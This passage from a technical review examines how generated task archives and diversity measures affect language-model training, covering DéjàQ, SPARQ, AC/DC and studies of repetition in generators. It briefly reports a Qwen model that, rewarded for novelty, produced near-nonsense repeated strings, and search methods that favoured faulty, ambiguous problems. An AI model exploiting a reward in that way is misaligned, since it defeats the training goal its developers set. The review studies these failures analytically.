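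Training on a varied archive of learnable tasks can improve a model, but few experiments isolate whether the improvement comes from having more tasks, tasks better matched to the learner, or more varied tasks.

### Estimating learnability

The formula is the variance of a result that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Variance matters when developers train language models on problems with checkable answers. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model answers the same problem several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing about which answers are correct. With six answers per problem, this happens 53% of the time when p is 0.1 or 0.9, but only 3% when p is 0.5.

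Nobody knows p exactly, so a program has to estimate it from K attempts. If p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed, the estimate in *DéjàQ* is

K/(K − 1) · p̂(1 − p̂)

The factor K/(K − 1) corrects a bias: on average, p̂(1 − p̂) is lower than p(1 − p). Suppose p is 0.5 and the learner makes two attempts. Half the time both attempts have the same result, and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0. The other half of the time it is 0.25. The average is 0.125, half the true value of 0.25, and the factor 2/(2 − 1) doubles it.

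The estimate is right on average, but individual estimates are noisy. With six attempts, three successes give an estimate of 0.30, which is higher than true learnability can be. A task with p = 0.1 gets an estimate of 0 more than half the time. A grid keeps the highest scores in each cell, so it tends to keep tasks whose estimates were too high by luck.

### An archive that changes during training

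For *DéjàQ*, the version of MAP-Elites that uses learnability as its fitness, Röpke, Coward and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on stored maths word problems. The same model was both student and teacher, altering stored problems to make new ones while it trained.

The seed problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems built from templates with changeable details. The grid has one axis, the setting of the problem, with eight values: personal life, professional, economic, recreational, events, scientific, technical and environmental. The cell size in the published configuration is four, so the archive would hold about 32 problems at a time.

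To make a new problem, the program picks a stored problem with high learnability and a setting whose cell is doing poorly. The teacher rewrites the problem to fit that setting. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original, as measured by BLEU. Otherwise the student attempts it K times, and the program stores it if its estimated learnability is high enough to displace a problem in that cell. When choosing practice problems for the student, the program favours those with high learnability and those added recently.

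Scores go out of date as the student improves, so the program repeatedly multiplies them by 0.95. After ten rounds of decay, a stored problem with a score of 0.24 falls to 0.14, and a new problem with a score of 0.16 can replace it. Whenever the student practises a stored problem, the program replaces the old score with a new measurement.

Errors can also spread, because a faulty problem can become the parent of more faulty ones. To limit this, the program replaces a small share of the archive with seed problems at regular intervals and chooses heavily altered problems as parents less often.

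The grid doesn't control variation outside its one axis. During development, smaller models sometimes rewrote problems in Spanish or a mix of Spanish and English. The maths was still valid, but training on these problems did not improve scores on English tests.

### The fog bank problem

Röpke and colleagues illustrate the alterations with a problem about a fog bank covering a city. The fog takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles, and the city is 72 miles across, so covering it takes (72/9) × 256 = 2,048 minutes.

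The setting change moves the fog to a scientific experiment, where it takes 256 minutes to cross every 9 kilometres of a field 72 kilometres wide. The quantities and reasoning stay the same, so the program can keep the answer of 2,048.

The distractor change adds a sentence about fog creeping over the rooftops. The answer is again 2,048, but the student has to recognise that the sentence is irrelevant.

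The structural change, which the researchers call symbolic, alters the calculation, so the teacher has to work out a new answer. The fog now starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes, or 0.25 miles per minute, and its speed "decreases uniformly" to half that by the far side of the city. The teacher's answer was 384 minutes.

The answer of 384 minutes is correct if the speed falls evenly over time. The average speed is then halfway between 0.25 and 0.125, or 0.1875 miles per minute, and 72/0.1875 = 384. But the speed could also fall evenly over distance, with half of the decrease happening by the middle of the city. The fog then spends longer at low speeds, and the crossing takes (72/0.125) × ln 2, or about 399 minutes. The first reading is more common in physics, but the text doesn't rule out the second. A student that answers 399 gets no reward, even though its solution is defensible.

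### Accuracy after training

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests, with 95% confidence intervals. Symbolic has problems like the seeds. P1 makes them harder by adding one clause, and P2 by adding two. MATH-500 has a different and generally harder kind of problem. GPT-5 wrote the last test, which uses unusual settings (such as dreams) and formats (such as diary entries).

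| Method | Symbolic | P1 | P2 | MATH-500 | GPT-5's unusual problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 77.4 ± 1.2 | 62.6 ± 1.9 | 68.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 3.0 |
| Seed problems at random | 85.4 ± 1.0 | 63.4 ± 1.3 | 51.6 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 4.2 | 81.6 ± 3.4 |
| Seed problems chosen by learnability | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 64.2 ± 1.3 | 46.4 ± 2.0 | 63.2 ± 4.2 | 79.6 ± 3.5 |
| DéjàQ, setting changes | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 84.1 ± 1.0 | 64.4 ± 1.9 | 67.4 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 3.0 |
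| DéjàQ, all three changes | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.0 | 65.5 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 4.0 | 89.0 ± 2.7 |

On Symbolic and P1, both versions of DéjàQ beat the untrained model by more than six points. The seeds include all of GSM-Symbolic's templates, so the student was probably trained on templates that also appear in the Symbolic test. This overlap can't fully explain the gain, because ordinary training on the same templates lowered the score.

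The gains on unfamiliar problems are much less certain. With all three changes, the model's score on MATH-500 went from 68.0 before training to 69.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The same is true of the gain from 86.6 to 89.0 on GPT-5's problems. The published intervals also do not seem to include variation between training runs, since the number of questions alone gives exactly the published ± 4.1 for a score of 68% on 500 questions.

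The improvement on MATH-500 is larger when measured against ordinary training on the seeds, at 7.0 points. Most of that difference arose because ordinary training lowered the model's score by 5.4 points. Röpke and colleagues suggest that the model's developers had already tuned it carefully, and that more practice on basic problems disrupted that tuning. Training on altered problems seems to have prevented the loss, but it did little to raise the score above its starting point.

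### What the controls separate

The run that chose seed problems by learnability is the most useful control. It had the same grid, scores and decay as DéjàQ, but filled the cells with fresh seed problems instead of altered ones. It did worse than the untrained model on every test in the table, so at least with these seeds, the grid and learnability score do not produce the gain without the alterations.

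No run tests whether the grid is necessary. Researchers could test this by asking the teacher for the same alterations with randomly chosen settings, then selecting from all the new problems in one pool. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would come from altering and selecting problems, not from dividing them by setting. The poetry results in the QDAIF study suggest that this could happen, since GPT-4 did about as well when given a random genre and tone as when it rewrote poems from a grid. The runs also lack a control that keeps altered problems at random, regardless of their learnability.

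The two versions of DéjàQ do allow a comparison between kinds of variety. Setting changes vary only the theme, yet they produced nearly all of the gain on Symbolic and P1, which is plausible because these tests reuse familiar calculations in new stories. The version with structural changes scored about two points higher on both MATH-500 and GPT-5's problems. Röpke and colleagues conclude that combining changes helps models generalise, but these differences are also within the margin of error.

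### Faulty problems with high scores

To measure how many problems were faulty, Röpke and colleagues ran the search for 100 rounds of alterations without training the student and had GPT-5 mini check every problem. They did this once with the original model and once with the models DéjàQ had trained.

| Alterations | Invalid problems, original model | Invalid problems, trained model |
|---|---|---|
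| Setting changes | 22.2% ± 2.9 | 35.7% ± 3.3 |
| All three changes | 43.7% ± 3.4 | 36.6% ± 3.4 |

The original model made more mistakes with all three changes, as one would expect when it has to invent a new calculation and solve it. Training lowered that error rate but raised the rate for changes of setting, even though these should not affect the answer.

Learnability was supposed to filter out faulty problems, because a student's answer rarely matches a wrong answer key. Problems with higher learnability were less likely to be invalid with the original model, but more likely to be invalid with the trained models.

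The fog bank problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong student always solves the problem correctly as it reads it, but its reading matches the answer key's in only 60% of attempts. Its success rate is 0.6, so the learnability is 0.24, close to the maximum. A sound problem that the same student solves 95% of the time has a learnability of 0.05. As students improve, sound problems lose their high scores, while ambiguous ones can keep theirs indefinitely. Röpke and colleagues similarly suggest that new problems that are both valid and challenging become harder to find as the student gets stronger, so invalid ones take up a larger share.

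In a second experiment that supports this, Röpke and colleagues altered 200 seed problems ten times in a row without selecting for learnability. The share of invalid problems did not rise significantly with the number of alterations, and the trained models made fewer invalid problems than the original model. The extra faults with setting changes appeared only when the search selected parents by learnability. Since training rewards the model only for solving problems, the researchers propose training it to write them too.

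### Variety with a fixed number of problems

To test whether variety itself helps, an experiment has to change the variety of the training problems while keeping their number the same. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *SPARQ*, after a less controlled one had given the opposite result.

They started from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. Gemma-2-27B altered these to make new ones, and a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the student, attempted each new problem 16 times. The program discarded problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% and gave the rest a quality score of 1 minus the success rate. This score favours harder problems than learnability does. A problem solved in 2 of 16 attempts has a quality score of 0.875, near the top of the scale, but a learnability of only 0.11. Another model labelled each problem with up to three of 100 skills.

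Havrilla and colleagues first compared four ways of choosing which problem to alter next. The simplest picked seed problems at random. The most elaborate, which resembled MAP-Elites, stored the hardest solvable problems for each combination of skills and picked parents evenly across the combinations. Each of the other two used only one of these ideas, either spreading the choice across skills or adding hard new problems to the pool of parents.

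The elaborate method produced the most variety. After 100,000 problems, its training data covered about 3,000 combinations of skills, compared with 2,000 for the simplest method. But the student learned less from that data. It scored 38% on the MATH test without generated problems, 47% with the simplest method's problems, and 44% with the elaborate method's. The simplest method also did best on AIME, a harder competition that was not a source of the training problems.

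This result doesn't show that variety is harmful, because the methods differed in other ways. They generated equal numbers of problems, but the simplest method yielded usable ones more consistently. The elaborate method also used faulty problems as parents for new ones, which probably produced more faulty problems. Havrilla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the answers and found that the problems the student solved least often were the most likely to be invalid. These problems had high quality scores, so the method stored them and reused them.

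For the controlled test, the researchers used a single pool of 300,000 problems from the simplest method. About 150,000 were usable, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each. They drew training sets of equal size from this pool, between 4,096 and 32,768 problems. They chose the problems at random, by quality score, by how many different skills the set covered, or by both quality and skill coverage.

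On MATH, choosing training examples for variety worked no better than choosing them at random, while choosing for quality helped. Choosing for both worked best, beating random choice by up to 3 points. With the best such set of 32,768 examples, the student scored 45.5%, close to the 47% it scored with 500,000.

Variety made more difference on AIME. The student found the right answer to 25% of the test questions after training on the varied set and 19% after training on the random set, with 32,768 problems in each set and 96 attempts per question. The varied set did about as well as the one chosen for both variety and quality. Its advantage over the random set became clear only with 16 or more attempts per question. This may be because the student had learned more approaches, so extra attempts were more likely to include one that worked.

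This is some of the most direct, though limited, evidence that variety helps on unfamiliar problems. AIME has 30 problems a year, so if the test used a single year, 6 points would be about two problems. The varied sets may also have differed in difficulty, since rare combinations of skills could be harder than common ones. The experiment selected problems from a finished pool, so it is better evidence for filtering after generation than for using a grid to steer generation.

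The study also suggests that some faulty problems do little harm as training data. When Havrilla and colleagues raised a training set's average quality score from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy on MATH rose by more than 2.5 points, even though the harder problems included more invalid ones. Faulty problems seem to do more harm when the generator uses them as parents for new problems.

### Evolving tasks and models together

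*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, AC/DC, which changes the learners as well as the tasks. It maintains an archive of tasks and an archive of language models, and the contents of each determine what survives in the other.

The program makes new models by merging the parameters of two existing ones and adding small random changes, instead of having models learn by practice. The two merged models must descend from the same base model. In each of 50 generations, the program makes eight new models, tests them on up to 250 tasks, and keeps at most 16 models as parents. A model with a lower overall score can still be kept if it solves tasks that stronger models fail.

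Every five generations, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes new tasks, each with a question, an answer and a program that scores responses. The share of models that solve the parent task determines whether the new task should be harder, easier or of a new kind. The system then uses embeddings to find the three most similar tasks in the archive, and a language model judges whether the new task differs enough from them. Qwen also attempts its own task and corrects errors, and the system removes tasks that no model can solve.

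At the end, the program picks three or eight models that together solve as many of the generated tasks as possible. Dai and colleagues test this group on standard benchmarks and count a question as solved if at least one model answers it correctly. They call this measure coverage, but it is unrelated to the share of filled cells in a grid.

The fairest comparisons allow every method the same number of answers. The table shows the percentage of questions solved with eight answers, averaged over eight benchmarks.

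| Model family | One model, asked eight times | Three seed models, eight answers in all | Eight AC/DC models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 71.2 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.3 | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 53.3 | 53.6 | 60.4 |

AC/DC beats asking one model eight times by 2.0 points on average, but nearly all of that advantage comes from DeepSeek. The average across the three Qwen families is 0.4 points. In all three, AC/DC did worse than sampling the three seed models, which specialise in maths, code and general instructions. Dai and colleagues object that this baseline finds no new models and that its split of eight answers among the seed models was arbitrary and hand-tuned. With a fifth family, Llama 3, AC/DC scored 4 points below one model asked eight times, which they attribute to seed models that merge badly.

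These comparisons test the whole system, but removing the novelty filter comes closer to testing task variety. Without the filter, the score with Qwen2 fell by 0.50 points for a group of three models and by 0.37 for a group of eight. Other choices had larger effects. When Dai and colleagues left out the code-writing task, one of four seed tasks, the average score with Qwen2.5 rose by 1.9 points for three models and 1.4 for eight, although the group of eight did worse on a coding benchmark.

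Dai and colleagues also report that changing the tasks over time beats a fixed set, 67.9 to 64.3 with eight models. The fixed-set score comes from generation 5 of an AC/DC run, just before the tasks first changed. They argue that progress would have stopped there, because few new models entered the archive when they ran a related method on fixed tasks. But the models at generation 5 had evolved for only a tenth of the run, so the gap combines the effect of new tasks with that of 45 more generations. Running 50 generations on fixed tasks would separate the two effects.

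A comparison with that related method, Dominated Novelty Search, comes closer to such a control. Dominated Novelty Search evolved Qwen2 models on 200 fixed benchmark problems. With eight models, it solved 65.0% of test questions, compared with 66.9% for AC/DC. With three models, it was slightly ahead, 58.4% to 58.2%. The two methods also chose their final models differently and used different kinds of task, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

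AC/DC's tasks were much more reliable than DéjàQ's. Three human experts reviewed 47 of them and rated 97.8% as correct. They rated 68.9% as unlike standard benchmark questions, compared with 10.2% of actual benchmark questions. AC/DC's generator was about ten times the size of DéjàQ's teacher and checked its own output, so the higher reliability probably reflects the extra compute used for generation as well as the method.

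### Other controlled tests

Experiments with very small models show why variety might help. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. A model trained on only a few urns can memorise their mixes of colours and treat every new sequence as coming from one of them. With many urns, it does better to estimate each new mix from the balls drawn so far. The study consistently found that greater task diversity moved models from memorising to estimating. These tasks are far simpler than generated environments, so the amount of variety they required is a poor guide to how much a language model needs.

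*Forge* (2026) compared training language models by reinforcement learning on ten types of optimisation problem with training on three. The total amount of data was about the same, because each of the ten types had 3.3 times less. The average score on unfamiliar tests was 53.6 with ten types and 53.0 with three. *Forge* presents this as evidence that variety matters more than quantity, but a gap of 0.6 points is too small to support that. It supports only the more modest conclusion that spreading the data over more types did not reduce performance on unfamiliar tests.

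Jung and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of maths problems, varying the reasoning helped much more than varying the characters. Together with SPARQ's result for skills, this suggests that the kind of variety matters more than the number of categories. Neither experiment showed a large gain on unfamiliar tests from choosing problems by theme alone.

Even an experiment with a fixed number of problems can be misleading, because a wider set of tasks is more likely to include one closely related to the test task, and that one task may explain the model's success. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trains small networks on between one and sixteen arithmetic tasks and tests them on new ones, such as finding the number before a given number. In control runs, it removes the training tasks most closely related to the test, such as finding the next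 number. Adding tasks also leaves less training for each, which could bias the result in the opposite direction, so the study trains one version on sixteen tasks for twice as long, giving each task as much training as it would get in a set of eight. *Forge* and SPARQ would be more convincing with similar controls for closely related tasks.

Reinforcement learning in simulated worlds is closer to OMNI-EPIC's setting. The OMNI-EPIC experiments did not test whether agents generalise. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents for 100 million steps on one collection of tasks and then for another 100 million on a second. It varied one feature of the first collection at a time: the number of layouts (1 to 10,000), the number of ways of assigning objects (1 to 10,000) or the number of task structures (1 to 256). The amount of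 training stayed the same, so more variety meant less practice on each task.

Variety in the first collection helped agents transfer what they had learned, but variety also made continual learning harder, according to the study, which included a longer test in which agents trained on ten collections in succession without resetting their networks. Systems that keep changing the task archive while they train a single model or agent, as DéjàQ and DiCode do, could face the same trade-off.

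## Where variety still runs out

A generator can return to a narrow set of tasks even when the archive, judge or grid meant to keep them varied works as intended. This *residual collapse* differs from the repetition that a bare prompt produces without any such remedy. Dynamic Context Evolution, for example, kept only about a quarter of its initial diversity score with steering and filters both running.

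Some slowdown is unavoidable as the common ideas run out. Beyond that, a remedy could fail in four ways:

- Past ideas in the prompt may prime the generator to return to them, or the list may grow too long for the generator to use.
- The judge may overlook the same kinds of task as the generator, because both learned from similar text.
- Tasks may fill every cell of a grid and still share one structure.
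- Repeated rewriting may leave more and more of each parent task unchanged.

### Four thousand research ideas

A generator can repeat itself heavily even when its prompt lists all its past ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, such as prompting methods that make language models more factual. Each prompt contained six sample ideas, the titles and abstracts of ten papers, and the titles of all previous ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

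Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the total number of non-duplicates levelled off.

Priming is one possible explanation. A language model's output depends partly on the words in its prompt, so naming an idea could make the model more likely to repeat it, even when the instruction is to avoid it. If so, listed ideas would return more often with the list than without it. Another possible explanation is the length of the list, which would reach 40,000 words if titles average ten words. If length is the problem, a short list of relevant titles would work better than the full one. Si and colleagues made neither comparison.

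Their result is also consistent with the list having no effect. In the earlier invented example, where 100 of 1,000 ideas share 90% of the probability, 4,000 independent draws would produce about 420 different ideas, or 11% of the draws, and new ideas would become rarer as the draws continued.

The count of 200 may also be too low, because late ideas have many chances to match an earlier one by accident. Suppose one in 1,000 pairs of truly different ideas exceeds the threshold. If such matches were independent, an idea that follows 4,000 others would have a 98% chance of counting as a duplicate. Si and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting pairs of ideas, which is reasonable for judging single pairs but does not control for the growing number of comparisons.

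Short lists of ideas to avoid seem to help. Lingo and Chhajer gave their generators at most fifteen such ideas, alongside other instructions, and the generators then proposed fewer near-duplicates. Long lists may prime a generator to repeat itself, but this is still a conjecture.

### A memory used as a blacklist

A more recent study, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), changed what models were told to do with their memory. Three copies of a language model talk to each other with no topic, goal or assigned role. Their prompt places them in an infinite space where they may do anything. Each copy sees the recent conversation and some older messages that a program retrieves from an archive. The setup resembles a task generator with an archive, but it produces conversation, which nobody checks or uses to train an agent.

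The researchers joined the text of every ten rounds into one document and embedded it. They used two main measures, with e_t as the embedding of the t-th document:

distance from the start = 1 − cos(e_t, e_1)

distance between runs = the average of 1 − cos(e_t, e′_t) over pairs of separate runs

Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each held three conversations of 1,000 rounds. The models kept using new words, but the last 500 rounds stayed close to the first ten, at an average distance of 0.192.

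The researchers then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in 200-round conversations with three runs per model. One changed the prompt to include the line "MEMORY is a blacklist, not a seed". The models had to identify the main topics and style of their earlier messages, then choose a direction that differed in at least three respects, such as subject, setting and format. They also had to include names, objects or actions absent from memory, and start again if they noticed repetition.

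The table shows the estimated change compared with the standard prompt. Positive numbers mean more variety.

| Model | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | +0.089 | −0.054 |
| Phi-4 | +0.058 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.050 | −0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.019 | −0.041 |

None of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. The researchers conclude that no intervention reliably restored variety, and the table supports that, but the blacklist may still have helped. All four models moved further from the start with it, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to go either way. GPT-4-mini's gain is also large compared with its standard score of about 0.12. Three runs per model are too few to tell a moderate benefit from none.

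Separate runs did not become more different from each other, and with GPT-5.6 Luna they became significantly more alike. One conjecture is that a model that avoids its most common subjects turns to the same next most common ones in every run. A developer would then see variety within a run but much the same tasks in the next.

### Whether memory causes the narrowing

When the researchers removed the archive of old messages from GPT-4-mini's conversations, both distances fell, with the distance between runs dropping by 0.18 from about 0.28. Variety should have increased if the archive had been priming the model to repeat itself, so this result counts against that explanation. The recent conversation stayed in the prompt, however, and could still have had that effect.

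Choosing a more varied sample of old messages did not help either. The standard program retrieves the most relevant messages, while an alternative spread its choices over recent and distant rounds and skipped near-duplicates. The alternative did not significantly change the distance from the start, and it made separate runs more alike with GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. A task generator that shows a varied sample of its archive may therefore gain less than its developers expect.

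The study also suggests how repetition might build up inside a network. The researchers replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B and examined its induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In 61.1% of 759 such cases, the model's top prediction was the continuation that had been most common earlier. These components could also copy titles from a list of ideas to avoid. But the conversations contained no such lists, and copying from context is useful in most writing, so the finding shows only a possible mechanism for priming.

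A decoding rule that penalised words at each step if they would make Llama 3 8B's message resemble recent ones reduced variety. The distance from the start fell from 0.144 to 0.110, and the distance between runs fell from 0.214 to 0.108.

### What an average hides

The two distances have a weakness that matters for task generation. An embedding of a long text behaves roughly like an average of its parts, and averages of varied collections can be very similar. Suppose each document combines thirty messages on thirty different subjects, and any two messages have a similarity of 0.3. The similarity between the averages of two such documents is

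30 × 0.3 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 0.93

Their distance is only 0.07, even if no subject ever returns. So a conversation that introduces thirty new subjects every ten rounds could score well below the 0.192 of the standard runs. For the same reason, a generator that writes a varied batch of tasks each time could look collapsed.

Other measures do suggest that the standard conversations narrowed. A statistical model grouped words that occur together into 20 topics, and the effective number of topics in ten rounds fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The Vendi score, divided by the number of texts compared, fell only from 0.716 to 0.696. But the significance tests of the blacklist prompt used the two distances, so the prompt may have increased variety within each ten rounds without improving its score.

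The distance between runs can also rise without an increase in variety. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for moving away from earlier text, and the distance between runs rose by 0.26, but the model was producing near-nonsense. The runs differed because each had got stuck repeating different strings. One run, for example, repeated variations on "next step" in English and Chinese.

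### A judge with the generator's blind spots

A judge cannot correct for a missing type of task if it doesn't detect that the type is missing. OMNI-EPIC's judge accepted nearly everything its generator wrote, possibly because both miss the same types of task or because the judge's prompt was lenient.

A researcher could test for shared blind spots by adding human-written tasks to an archive's candidates, choosing kinds of task that the generator never produces. A judge that shares the generator's blind spots would rate these as no more novel or interesting than another variation on a stored task, while human judges would rate them higher. No published experiment appears to have done this, so shared blind spots are still a conjecture.

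Si and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank its own ideas in a tournament of paired comparisons and sent the top 49 to expert reviewers. One of the researchers also picked 49 ideas by hand from the same pool, and only 17 appeared in both selections. The difference could reflect a blind spot in the model, but it could also be a matter of taste. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and compared their rankings of the best and worst ideas, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

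The same experiment shows how a judge that sees ideas one at a time can miss repetition. Reviewers rated the generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts, on average 5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10. Each reviewer saw only a few ideas, after a program had removed the duplicates, so reviewers would have needed to see the archive to notice that the generator had repeated itself thousands of times.

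Later work weakened the finding about novelty. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them, some from experts and some from a language model. When reviewers scored the ideas again, the scores of the generated ideas fell significantly more than those of the expert ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the expert ideas now ranked higher on many measures. Judgements based on descriptions alone had favoured the generated ideas, and a judge that screens task descriptions before any agent trains on the tasks could make the same error.

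*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the types of idea that people and models produce. The researchers took many published papers, reconstructed the earlier work that led to each one, and had language models propose an idea from that work. Within a classification of research ideas, the models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of types than the papers' ideas did. Because the measure counts types of idea, removing near-duplicates would not fix this lack of variety.

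The study also gives a reason to doubt the strongest version of the blind-spot argument. A language model sorted the ideas, and its labels were consistent with human judgements. Models can therefore recognise types of idea that they seldom propose, at least when someone supplies the list of types. A model of interestingness has a harder task because it must detect missing types without such a list.

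### Fifteen rounds of terminal tasks

A system that rewrites its own tasks provides the best evidence on uniform structure and retained text, and some evidence against collapse. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has an instruction, a set of files and software, a reference solution, and a hidden program that checks the result. Li and colleagues started with 639 tasks from records of real terminal sessions and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to make them longer over 15 rounds.

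To rewrite a task, the system takes these steps:

1. It picks one of 40 kinds of change that suits the task's files and tools.
2. It extends the reference solution and adds whatever files or software the new steps need.
3. It updates the checking program and the instruction to match.
4. It runs the solution in a fresh environment and discards the task if the check fails and limited repairs don't help.
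5. It makes accepted tasks available as parents for the next round.

The system limits how many parents can share an ancestor, category or type of change, which keeps a few tasks from dominating. It produced 37,484 tasks at about 5 US cents each. The median reference solution grew from 67 lines in the first round to 374 in the last.

Of the 639 starting tasks, only 363 had descendants in round 1, and 218 of these still had descendants in round 15. But the tasks in round 15 were spread fairly evenly across those 218. No starting task accounted for more than 0.77% of them, compared with 0.46% if all 218 had contributed equally.

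Li and colleagues see no sign of collapse and think the process could continue well beyond 15 rounds. In support of this, the share of candidates that passed the checks was nearly the same in round 15 (78.0%) as in round 1 (77.5%). The number of surviving lineages is less reassuring. It can only fall, because no starting tasks are added later, and it fell by about 4% per round from round 2 to round 15. At that rate, another 15 rounds would leave about 124 of the original 639.

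### Steady categories, more similar tasks

If tasks keep one structure as a grid fills, their spread over categories should hold steady while the tasks grow more alike. The terminal tasks show this pattern. They span 19 categories, such as security and databases, and the effective number of categories was 11.2 at the start and 11.1 in round 15. Over the 15 rounds, the median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour in the same round rose from 0.223 to 0.464. In round 15, one task in twenty had a neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.703.

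The steady category proportions are weaker evidence of variety than they appear. Li and colleagues sorted tasks by ancestry, so every descendant of a database task counts as a database task, however much it has been rewritten. The limits on parents also keep the proportions steady. Relabelling the finished tasks by what an agent must do would be a better test. Even by ancestry, some small categories shrank or disappeared. Network and web tasks fell from 3.1% to 0.9%, and machine learning tasks, 0.3% of the starting set, had disappeared by round 5.

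The rise in similarity may overstate the narrowing. The measure counts shared words and symbols in the instruction, solution and checking program. Longer scripts can contain more common commands, so two unrelated scripts could share more text in round 15 than in round 1. A typical task still shared less than half its text with its closest neighbour, which rules out wholesale copying. But the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and two scripts with little text in common could still follow the same procedure.

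The experiment therefore doesn't establish how far the tasks converged on a single structure. A researcher could settle part of the question by comparing the sequence of operations in tasks from different categories. If database and security tasks increasingly followed the same sequence, the tasks would be losing variety even though their categories still differed.

### What a rewrite leaves in place

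Rewriting keeps a larger share of the parent as tasks grow, largely because the same number of added lines makes up less of a longer solution. The median solution gained 307 lines over 14 rounds of rewriting, or about 22 per round. Adding 22 lines to a 67-line solution makes about a quarter of the result new, but when the same addition brings a solution to 374 lines, only about 6% is new.

The measured changes were somewhat larger, because rewriting also alters existing text. Li and colleagues report that in round 15 the median novelty of a task relative to its parent was 0.36 for the instruction, 0.33 for the checking program and 0.18 for the solution, where 0 means no new text. They also report that later rewrites kept more of their parents than earlier ones did. Of the four mechanisms, this one has the most direct support, although the evidence comes from a single system that lengthens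 its tasks on purpose. A system that replaced parts of a task without lengthening it might not show the same trend.

Tasks that keep text from their ancestors can still teach different skills, since a long task can combine several procedures that its ancestors used separately. These tasks also became harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of sampled tasks within four attempts in round 1, but only 2.5% in round 15. Such late tasks would have very low learnability for a learner of similar ability, so they might add little to training even if they were varied.

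Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on successful attempts at the tasks. Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of terminal skills, rose from 41.2% to 42.3% with data from one round, 44.6% with two and 47.9% with three. Each added round brought more data as well as harder tasks. These comparisons show that early rewrites are useful for training, but they stop long before round 15, so they don't show whether the growing similarity limits what a model learns.

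### Mixed models

Combining different models could in principle help with both priming and shared blind spots, because each might supply ideas the others lack. In the conversation study, a group of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 did no better than groups of identical models. The distance from the start changed by −0.011, well within chance, and the distance between runs fell by 0.086. The researchers call the comparison exploratory because it pools groups built from different models. The result is consistent with the overlap in common ideas between models from different developers.

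The models did keep recognisable differences. A classifier trained on short conversations among identical models correctly identified which of five models wrote a passage in the 1,000-round conversations 97.4% of the time. Developers might therefore get more variety by running different models separately and pooling their tasks than by having the models respond to each other. But the classifier may be detecting style, so the gain might be mostly in wording.

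### Outside text and starting tasks

Outside text can move a model to a new subject, but the effect may not last. Every 30 rounds, the researchers added unrelated passages to the prompts in GPT-4-mini's conversations. The passages shifted the conversation for a while, but it then returned to its usual range. Over the whole run, the distance from the start rose by 0.052, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The passages never entered the archive, so later prompts contained no direct trace of them.

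A temporary shift might be enough for task generation, because a developer can put a different document in every prompt and each task only has to reflect its own. The conversation experiment tested whether one push leads to continuing exploration, which is a harder goal.

The outside text also has to vary between runs. In another condition, the researchers assigned each of the three speakers a detailed biography of a real scholar, such as the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, and used the same three biographies in every run. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the distance from the start fell by 0.069 and the distance between runs fell by 0.090, and both drops were significant. One likely reason is that the shared biographies drew every conversation towards the same subjects.

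Si and colleagues varied the papers from one prompt to the next, but 95% of the ideas still counted as duplicates. The papers came from a pool of at most 120 on the given topic, which limited how much variety they could add. There was no comparison run without the papers, so the size of their effect is unknown.

Fresh starting tasks are the obvious remedy for disappearing lineages, but Li and colleagues found that they produced fewer valid tasks. In a three-round trial, they compared rewriting the previous round's tasks with going back to the original 639 each time. On average, 74.1% of candidates passed the checks when the system built on earlier rewrites, compared with 65.9% when it returned to the originals. A developer who started afresh would therefore lose about one valid task in nine. Li and colleagues did not report whether the tasks from fresh starts were less alike.

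### Human contributions

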